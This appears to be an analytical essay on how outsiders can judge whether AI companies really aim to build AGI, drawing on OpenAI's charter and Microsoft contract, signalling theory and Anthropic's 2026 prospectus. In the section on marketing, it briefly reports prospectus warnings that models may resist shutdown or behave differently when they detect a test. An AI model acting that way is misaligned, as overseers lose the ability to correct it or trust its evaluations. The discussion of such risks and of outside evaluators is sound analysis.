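The sociology of expectations explains why the revenue target appeared. Its researchers study how promises about a future technology attract money, staff and allies before the technology exists. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup, Harro van Lente and others, reviews the field. Van Lente had earlier described how an accepted promise turns into a requirement, because the people who made it have to deliver something once others have invested on the basis of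 it.

That is close to what happened at OpenAI. Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see the $100 million before Microsoft would make its next investment, of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing team. The promise of AGI had helped bring in capital, which came with conditions that changed some employees' daily work.

If a company's mission statement is decoupled from its work, research should carry on much as before, whereas a promise that mobilises resources should change the work. OpenAI's promise probably changed both its research and its business, because the investment it attracted paid for computers and created pressure for revenue.

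### Evidence that a mission can steer research

The best-documented case of a mission guiding research comes from NASA. Andrew Carton's *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon* (2018) used archives to study how NASA staff in the 1960s came to see their daily tasks as part of the moon landing. President Kennedy had reduced several broad aims to one concrete objective with a deadline, and NASA's leaders set milestones towards it. An engineer could work backwards from a landing to the need for two spacecraft to dock in orbit, and from there to a specific problem to work on.

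Engineers get little guidance from a mission to build AGI, because people disagree about what AGI is and what it requires. A lab also needs a theory of how to get there. The Chinese lab DeepSeek stated its theory fairly openly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that the company was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, models that handle several kinds of data, and language itself. He compared mathematics and code to Go, as closed systems where a machine can check its results. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

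This is good evidence that the aim influenced the research, because Liang gave the reason before the result. It isn't conclusive, since some labs work on mathematics and code only because they want feedback that is easy to get or a product for programmers.

OpenAI's mission also seems to have had some influence. When it announced the Microsoft investment in 2019, OpenAI said that building a product would cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. By October 2020, however, it was selling access to GPT-3, so any effect the mission had in keeping OpenAI away from products was brief.

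### The charter and its definition

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and committed itself to four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. It said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so.

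The charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter also said that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, much as Sutskever had suggested in private.

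Most of these commitments are about conduct. On research, OpenAI promised to do the work needed to make AGI safe and to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, but it didn't name a method or a next problem. In testimony to Congress that same month, Clark (2018), OpenAI's strategy and communications director, described much of its research as pushing capabilities forward "in specific areas". The examples included new algorithms, tools for other researchers and a system that played the video game Dota 2. A good lab with no interest in AGI could have given the same list, but researchers who do want AGI also have to begin with particular problems, so the testimony is weak evidence either way about whether OpenAI was pursuing AGI.

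The definition usefully refers to something outside the laboratory, but it is hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure the milestone without deploying the system in the real world, and how to value many jobs. The word "most" is also ambiguous, because it could mean most occupations or most work by value. If office jobs made up 60 percent of occupations but earned 45 percent of wages, a system that outperformed people at every office job and no others would meet the first standard but not the second.

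OpenAI has not always used this definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could fit that description without being able to do plumbing, nursing or any other job that requires hands.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Vague wording is tolerable in a statement of purpose, but OpenAI also put the same idea into a contract. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft, which became public during Musk's trial, defined AGI almost exactly as the charter did. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

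OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared it would declare this too early. A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans, so a profitable but narrow product would not have been enough.

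The profit test gave the lawyers a specific number, but it is a very poor measure of intelligence because profits depend on competition. If five companies all had systems that could do most jobs, they might undercut one another until none could earn $100 billion, and all five would fail the test despite having AGI.

OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from a long delay. Fletcher and Khan suggest that the threshold may have rewarded postponement and vagueness. They also note that Musk's court filings claimed GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI, which, if true, would have put those models outside Microsoft's licence.

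In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI. The new agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own.

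With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI, but the question was no easier to answer. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria its members would use.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

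Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the terms. OpenAI (2026) said that Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion. The announcement never uses the term AGI. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

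### What the end of the clause reveals

The new terms suggest that both companies preferred fixed dates and a cap to an argument over whether AGI had arrived. They had been considering removing the clause since at least 2024, but they apparently renegotiated when they did because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract.

The change is weak evidence of when either company expected AGI. OpenAI might have agreed to keep paying until 2030 even if it expected to reach AGI by 2028. In return, it received a cap on the payments and the freedom to use other clouds, and either could be worth more than an earlier end date that an outside panel might refuse to grant. Microsoft would have wanted to remove the clause if it thought AGI was close, or if it simply disliked uncertainty.

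The change reveals even less about OpenAI's research, because the clause allocated money and rights rather than determining which experiments to run. OpenAI set its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 while the clause was in force, and was still working toward it in September 2026, five months after the new agreement. A company can drop AGI from a contract and still try to build it, or keep such a clause for years while working only on a chatbot.

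The change affects how to interpret a future announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI. Under the old terms, OpenAI had a direct financial reason to make that announcement. It may still want the publicity, but the announcement would no longer release it from payments to Microsoft.

### From the charter to the 2026 principles

The day before the new agreement, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission is the same as in the charter, but almost everything around it is different. OpenAI (2026) repeated the mission in its public policy agenda in June.

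The term AGI appears 12 times in the charter but only twice in the principles, which are more than twice as long. Altman does not define the term. The charter is about developing AGI safely and who will benefit from it, while the principles are largely about products, infrastructure and access. Altman writes that users should be able to "accomplish increasingly valuable tasks with our services".

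The promise to stop competing is missing too. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is more flexible because it has no trigger and doesn't oblige OpenAI to help a competitor win. But the charter has not lapsed, because the agreements with Delaware and California still refer to it.

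Some of the text defends decisions OpenAI had already made. Altman writes that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue may "look weird" but follows from a belief in universal prosperity. A company seeking market share might equally make the same purchases. The Decoder read the principles as justifying business decisions and pointed out that the fifth, adaptability, leaves OpenAI free to change course, though Altman promises to explain when and why the principles change.

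OpenAI's more specific statements are a better guide to its research than its goal of universal prosperity. For example, OpenAI expects that within a few years, AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress, which helps to explain why it is trying to build an automated researcher.

### From "AGI" to "superintelligence"

The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Later that year, he and Pachocki preferred to talk about the automated researcher. Others had already chosen different terms. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "powerful AI". His colleague Ben Mann prefers "transformative AI" and has proposed a test for it. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer would hire it without knowing it was an AI. AI becomes transformative when it passes for half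 of all jobs, weighted by money, which gives "most" a definite meaning.

The term "superintelligence", which usually means AI well beyond human ability, has spread furthest. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. By July 2025 its aim was "personal superintelligence" for everyone, and it had a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Microsoft announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, the month after its contract with OpenAI first allowed it to pursue AGI independently.

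Taken literally, a move from AGI to superintelligence raises a company's goal. It may also mean that the company thinks it has nearly reached the old goal, that the old term has become tiresome, or that investors like the new one. To find out, one has to check what changed in the research. At Meta a great deal changed in 2025, including the leadership and the amount it was willing to pay researchers. But although its goal had become more ambitious, Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October, including some at FAIR, its long-term research group.

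### Five other companies

| Organisation | Stated aim | More recent wording | Research that visibly serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | To "solve intelligence" and use it to solve other problems | AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks | Gemini models; agents such as AdA that learn in many simulated worlds |
| Meta | General intelligence, with open releases (2024) | "Personal superintelligence" (2025) | Large language models; V-JEPA 2, before LeCun left |
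| Microsoft | To help people and organisations "achieve more" | "Humanist superintelligence" (2025) | Its own general-purpose models; AI for medical diagnosis |
| Amazon's AGI unit | AGI, at least in its name; Amazon's own mission is about customers | Useful agents that act in digital and physical settings | Nova models; agents that operate a web browser |
| DeepSeek | To "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" | Still AGI in 2025 | Published methods for cheaper training and for reasoning, including R1 |

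The last column varies much less than the others. All five organisations train large general-purpose models and improve them with reinforcement learning, whether they call the result AGI, superintelligence or a useful agent, so a reader could not reliably match the research to the mission without the organisations' names.

The informative differences between the companies are in work that their products don't obviously need. AdA learned for weeks in an artificial world that no customer had asked for, and V-JEPA 2 came from a theory of intelligence that most of Meta's language-model researchers did not share. Amazon's unit has the most explicit name of the five, but an agent that fills in web forms is also something a large retailer and cloud company would want to sell. Its researchers may still have a larger aim, but the unit's name is very little evidence of one.

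### Definitions as political instruments

Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions of AGI "very clearly political instruments". They mean that a definition directs attention to certain abilities, makes the company's business model seem legitimate, and influences what partners, regulators and investors will demand as proof. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work and Google DeepMind in terms of cognitive tasks, while Microsoft treats it as a stage on the way to something else. Each choice affects what people measure and which problems the company can put off.

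There is good evidence that a company's definition of AGI influences what it measures. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test based on real work products from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. A company that defined AGI as the ability to learn like a child would have been unlikely to start with that test.

The claim about business models is harder to establish. OpenAI published its definition in 2018, two years before it sold access to a language model, so the definition can't have been written to defend ChatGPT. But the founders were already planning to raise money, and a definition in terms of economic value would not have deterred investors. A definition can also serve a company's interests and still describe what its researchers are trying to achieve, just as Kennedy had political reasons for choosing the moon landing and NASA's engineers still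 worked to achieve it.

### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who oppose treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, are less concerned with whether companies mean what they say. One of the six traps they describe is the "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides that people want different things. Another is "generality debt", which means using the promised generality of AGI to postpone decisions about what a system is for and how to test it. They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many different ones, and involve more people in choosing them.

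OpenAI's contract with Microsoft nearly demonstrates the first trap. The companies agreed on a definition of AGI in 2019, but within a few years they needed a profit test, then a panel, and finally an agreement that didn't depend on AGI.

Supporters of the goal can reasonably reply that a loose term can bring together people who disagree about methods, which is what Goertzel wanted when he promoted it. The field has also tried specific goals before, which produced the narrow expert systems that Nilsson complained about. A broad goal gave some researchers a reason to keep looking for general methods, which now do many of the specific jobs better.

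A lab can also keep AGI as its goal and meet much of the demand for specificity by naming intermediate goals. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher and the steps of the Alberta Plan are both specific enough that observers could tell whether they had been met. Naming such goals doesn't answer the objection about who gets to choose them, which would remain even if everyone agreed on what AGI meant. AGI may also be a less dominant goal than the criticism implies, since few respondents to the AAAI survey put it first. It is much more clearly dominant among the companies with the most money to spend on computers.

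## Judging a lab's intentions from outside

A company that wants AGI and a company that only wants customers can publish the same mission, buy the same chips and hire the same people. To tell them apart, an investor or regulator has to know what it means for an organisation to intend something, and then find evidence that would look different if the intention were different.

### What it takes for a company to intend something

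In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire because it commits a person to a plan. Someone who intends to fly to Nairobi on Friday, rather than merely longing to see the city, has to work out how to reach the airport, turn down a dinner that evening, and look for another flight if the airline cancels.

A lab that intends to build AGI should choose particular problems because of that goal, turn down some profitable projects that get in the way, and try another route when one fails. The philosopher Michael Bratman thought most plans start out incomplete, so the lab doesn't need to know in advance how to build AGI. But if the goal doesn't affect what anyone works on for years, the lab only wishes to build AGI and doesn't intend to.

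Companies make decisions through many people, who may want different things. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that a group can have beliefs and goals of its own if it forms them and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. They also show that a group's conclusion can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three directors agree that their company should aim at AGI only if it can build AGI and doing so would be good:

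| | Can we build it? | Would it be good? | Should we aim at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes directly on the aim, it rejects AGI by two votes to one. If it instead votes on the two questions and accepts whatever follows from the answers, it adopts AGI as its aim.

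The company's aim therefore depends on its procedures as well as its people's opinions, so a staff survey could give the wrong answer. Budgets, approved research plans and rules for cancelling projects are better evidence because they bind the whole organisation.

### Aiming at AGI or only expecting it

A company can expect its work to lead to AGI without aiming for AGI. Bratman discussed an example in which one wartime pilot bombs a school because killing the children will demoralise the enemy. Another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, but only the first pilot intends them. If someone evacuates the children, the first pilot needs a new target, while the second carries on as planned.

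Two companies might both expect their office assistants to develop into AGI by 2030. One is improving the assistants in order to reach AGI. The other wants better assistants and regards AGI as a likely side effect, which it may welcome or dread. If both learned that the assistants would keep making money but never become general, only the first would need to change its research.

LeCun's career came close to such a test. He thought language models were useful but would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to work on world models.

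A company that plans to build AGI purely to enrich its shareholders is still making an AGI effort, because people intend the means to their ends as well as the ends themselves. A pilot who kills children as a means to some further end intends to kill them, even if he takes no pleasure in it. The useful distinction is between companies whose plans depend on AGI and companies whose plans would work just as well without it.

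### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker has a reason to exaggerate.

Let *θ* be the share of a lab's research that really aims at AGI, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An investor wants to act on the true share, but the lab wants the investor to act as if the share were *θ* + *b*, where *b* measures how much the lab gains from seeming more ambitious than it is. The investor can't rely on an exact figure from the lab, because the investor would expect it to be too high and discount it, and the lab would then inflate it further.

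A vaguer statement can still be informative. If the lab can say either "mainly products" or "mainly AGI", honest use of the two statements is stable when the boundary between them is at

*θ* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. A lab at the boundary wants the investor to assume 0.4. If it says "mainly products", the investor assumes 0.15, the average of everything below the boundary. If it says "mainly AGI", the investor assumes 0.65. Both are 0.25 away from what the lab wants, so it doesn't care which it says. Labs below the boundary prefer to say "mainly products" because "mainly AGI" would overshoot the figure they want. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to 0, every lab says "mainly AGI", and the investor learns nothing.

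This explains why announcing an interest in AGI meant more in 2006, when it was risky and *b* was small or even negative, than it does for a start-up that can raise money by using the term.

### Acts that cost some companies more than others

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how actions can reveal information that words can't. In his model, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Employers can't tell them apart, but they can see how much education each has. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers, who may find studying easier, only 0.5.

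Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. If that education costs a more productive worker 0.75, the worker is left with 1.25, which is better than 1. If it costs a less productive worker 1.5, the worker is left with 0.5 and is better off without it. Education therefore separates the two groups, even if nobody learns anything useful.

The signal works because education costs some workers more than others. If a unit of education cost every worker 0.5, they would all buy it and employers would learn nothing from it, however much it cost in total.

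A costly signal of an AGI effort must be an act that is expensive unless the organisation's stated aim is real. Ten years of funding for the early steps of the Alberta Plan would qualify, because a company that doesn't want the finished agent would get very little for its money.

### How much a piece of evidence should change an outsider's mind

Bayes' rule makes this more precise:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | sincere) / P(evidence | insincere).

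Here a "sincere" lab is one that really has a plan to build AGI. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider starts 40 percent confident that a lab is sincere, which is odds of 2 to 3, and then considers each piece of evidence separately.

| Evidence | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mission statement that names AGI | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 44% |
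| Five years of expensive research that no product needs | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 91% |
| Very large computing contracts | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 44% |

The mission statement barely changes the outsider's confidence that the lab is sincere, because insincere labs publish one nearly as often as sincere ones. Finding a research programme raises that confidence a great deal, even though most sincere labs in the example don't have one. Not finding one is therefore only modest evidence of insincerity, and would lower the outsider's confidence from 40 to about 32 percent.

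Multiplying all the ratios together would be a mistake, since the pieces of evidence may have a common cause. An investor who likes the term AGI might be the reason for both the mission statement and the computing contracts.

### Why computing contracts settle so little

A computing contract may be stronger evidence of a lab's intentions than a sentence on its website, because the contract can commit the lab to spending money. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements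 without fixed amounts. According to The Indian Express, about 80 percent of the commitments in an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus were non-cancellable or payable whether or not the company used the capacity.

Companies don't sign contracts like these just to support a mission statement, but a company with no interest in AGI might also sign them if it expected enough customers. Anthropic had commercial reasons to expect rapid growth. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its latest quarterly revenue was about 12 times that of a year before. It told investors that demand for advanced AI would be limited "principally by the availability of compute".

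The contracts don't meet Spence's condition because they cost a commercial company no more than they cost one trying to build AGI. They may even push a sincere lab towards commerce. A company that owes $70.7 billion next year needs paying customers by then, and some of its researchers will probably have to help find them.

### Papers, jobs and the division of computing power

Publications let outsiders examine the research and see whether one problem leads to another. Their main weakness is that the lab chooses what to publish. It has good reason to keep its most valuable methods secret, so its papers may describe work that is old or that it considers unimportant. A company may also publish ambitious papers to attract recruits, a benefit OpenAI's founders understood.

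Job advertisements are weak evidence of a lab's intentions because they cost almost nothing. Hiring costs more, and is informative if the new staff have skills that the lab's products don't need. Hiring experts in reinforcement learning is less informative, because they are useful for building both AGI and a better coding assistant.

Resignations can be stronger evidence of what people inside a company believe. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at more than 10 percent. Leaving one of the world's fastest-growing companies is expensive, so the researcher probably meant the warning. But it shows only that some of Anthropic's staff expect extremely powerful systems, and the company could still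 be aiming at something else.

How a lab divides its computing power is better evidence of its intentions than how much it buys. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the research compute went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of models that OpenAI released. A company that was only expanding its product would not need to experiment on that scale.

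The estimate relies partly on press reports and on assumptions about the size of training runs. It also can't show what the experiments were for, and many may have been attempts to make the next chatbot cheaper.

Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research and development went to safety work, as did 12 percent of the computing power for research driven by AI. These percentages depend heavily on which total they are measured against. For example, if a lab used half its computing power to serve customers, 6 percent of the other half would be 3 percent of all its computing power.

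One week may not be typical, and it is unclear what counts as "safety work", since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that the draft prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. The figure is evidence of how responsibly the company develops AI, but has little bearing on whether it is trying to build AGI.

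A more useful figure would be the share of its compute that a lab spends over several years on research that none of its planned products need. Labs have little commercial reason to publish this figure.

### Private emails in court

The exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI* include evidence that no company would have volunteered, such as messages the founders wrote to one another without investors or regulators in mind.

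In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman to object that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. This is better evidence that the founders took AGI seriously than anything in OpenAI's charter, because people don't usually argue about who will control something they think is imaginary.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They had been running the lab with him for almost two years. If they were unsure, an outsider with only a few published papers and a mission statement should not expect to be certain of a lab's intentions.

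Court exhibits have other weaknesses. Musk's lawyers were looking for hypocrisy, so they had no reason to select routine messages about research. OpenAI complained that the lawyers had quoted Brockman's private journal out of context. Many of the most revealing documents date from 2017, when OpenAI was a small lab. A founder's private motive may also differ from the organisation's aim.

The verdict didn't clarify the lab's intentions either, because the jury never ruled on the merits. Few labs will ever have to disclose this much, and after this trial their executives will presumably be less candid in emails.

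### Evaluators who work inside the labs

A few outsiders can now see internal evidence without a lawsuit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluation group METR had access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

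Evaluators embedded in a company can compare its statements with its plans, its experiments and what its staff tell them. For instance, they could notice that a "superintelligence" team spent most of its time on advertising. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress depended on this kind of access.

Outside evaluators investigate dangers, and they may never be asked what a company is ultimately trying to build. They also lack the legal powers of bank examiners and have access only by agreement. Readers may have to take their conclusions on trust when the supporting evidence is redacted, as much of METR's best evidence was.

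Letting outside evaluators in is a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by doing so. It mainly signals honesty about risk, though, and is weaker evidence that a lab is pursuing AGI, because a lab with no interest in AGI could safely invite evaluators too.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must give US regulators before it sells shares to the public. It amended the filing on November 2 and November 10. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each and began trading on November 19, in the largest offering on record.

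Observer reports that Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting benefit. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and quoted the caveat "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The caveat concerns success, so it is no evidence that Anthropic lacks the aim. The purpose is too vague to reveal much, since "advanced AI" could describe almost anything the company might sell.

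In more specific passages, Anthropic describes a future "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to a Reuters analysis of the draft in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. It would control laboratory equipment and robots, and work for weeks with little or no human intervention. Such a system would be AGI by most definitions.

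The prospectus also contains a plan for getting there. The blogger thezvi, who read it closely, concluded that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. In June, Anthropic had used the same phrase for a stage that might arrive in "20XX?", when Claude could continuously improve future versions of itself. On thezvi's reading, by October the business depended on this happening.

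By Bratman's standard, this is much better evidence than the Company Purpose. It names a means and a next problem, and the business would have to change if the plan failed. The stated reason is commercial, but a company that needs a very general system to beat its competitors is still trying to build one.

Anthropic warned that it might be about to reach its own threshold for how much AI is accelerating its research. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus lists the related risks that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly.

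Anthropic's voting structure looks like a costly signal, but it is hard to interpret. The seven co-founders share 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and the company admits that their decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Investors may pay less for shares with so little power, but founders who care only about money or status often want control too. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. That arrangement is more informative because the founders gave something up, though how much is disputable, since thezvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

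### Why a false plan is risky and a frightening one is safe

A prospectus is more reliable than a blog post because the people responsible for it can be sued. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can claim damages if a registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company lied deliberately. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

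This liability applies to the version in force when the shares are sold. In October Anthropic (2026) said its registration statement had "not yet become effective", so the final November version matters most. Regulators had also been reading drafts since June and, according to The National Law Review, may ask a company to substantiate its claims.

A statement about an aim can be false, as an English court ruled in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had invited the public to lend it money to improve its buildings and expand its trade, when they really wanted the money to pay off pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the court found the directors liable.

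American law is similar. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it proves wrong, but that a company can be liable for stating an opinion it does not hold. If Anthropic's leaders had secretly given up on having AI build AI while telling investors that the business depended on it, they would have taken a serious legal risk. Promising to benefit humanity carries almost no legal risk, because courts generally treat vague optimism as "puffery" that no sensible investor relies on.

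Companies have an incentive to overstate risks in their warnings, because they may have to compensate investors if they leave out a serious risk but are rarely sued for exaggerating one. Lawyers therefore tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's is still long by comparison, with about 80 pages of risks in a 261-page draft, according to Hindustan Times, while SpaceX had about 38 out of 277.

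The law limits defensive writing in one useful way. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, Google's parent company, a US appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over a warning that described a security problem as a possibility when the company allegedly knew it had already happened. So if Anthropic had already concluded that it had passed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, it had a legal reason not to write, as it did, that it might soon reach that threshold. METR's finding that progress had nearly doubled also suggests that the warning was more than a formality.

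### The charge of marketing

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means advertising its products as so good that they are dangerous. On this view, its warnings need not be sincere. The accusation gained some support in June when, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

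thezvi criticises the prospectus from almost the opposite direction. In his view, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

Both criticisms could be partly right, since a company may dramatise risk for the public and soften it for investors. But the marketing theory explains some warnings better than others. A claim that AI will transform the economy more than electricity did could well attract money. It is harder to see how Anthropic gains by telling a bank that its models may resist shutdown or behave differently when they detect a test. Legal caution explains those warnings better. Either way, the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic is trying to build, because sincere and insincere companies would both have reasons to publish them.

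Anthropic's conduct has been mixed. In September Amodei joined the heads of rival labs in calling for a slowdown, and ten days later Anthropic released what it described as its most powerful model yet. It told investors in its prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. For now, the promise is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because making it required no sacrifice. It will become much stronger evidence if Anthropic holds back a finished model for months while competitors take its customers.

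### Labs that overstate their aims and labs that hide them

Outsiders can wrongly believe a company that is only using the term AGI to raise money, or overlook one that is building AGI and keeping quiet about it.

Regulators have begun to punish exaggeration about AI, mostly where the facts are easy to check. In March 2024, two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. Delphia, for example, had said it fed its clients' data into its models when it did not. It would be far harder to prove that a company had no intention of building AGI, because the company could point to a small research team and say the rest of the work would come later.

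Missing information can sometimes reveal a hidden project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so. The same approach would work badly on AI labs, because many have stopped publishing their methods simply to protect them from competitors.

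How much evidence an outsider should demand depends on which mistake would be worse. If wrongly treating a lab as an AGI effort costs *F*, and wrongly ignoring a real one costs *M*, it makes sense to treat the lab as an AGI effort when the probability that it is one exceeds

*F*/(*F* + *M*).

To use invented numbers again, a regulator might consider missing a real effort nine times as bad as a false alarm, and so treat a lab as a real effort if the probability that it is one exceeds 10 percent. An investor who wants to fund only real AGI research might consider a false alarm three times as bad as a missed opportunity, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. If both put the probability at 44 percent, the regulator should include the lab and the investor should not fund it, even though they agree about the evidence.

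Labs will respond to whatever evidence outsiders use. If regulators start counting the researchers who work on general-purpose agents, a lab that wants to avoid attention can change those researchers' job titles much more easily than it can do without them.
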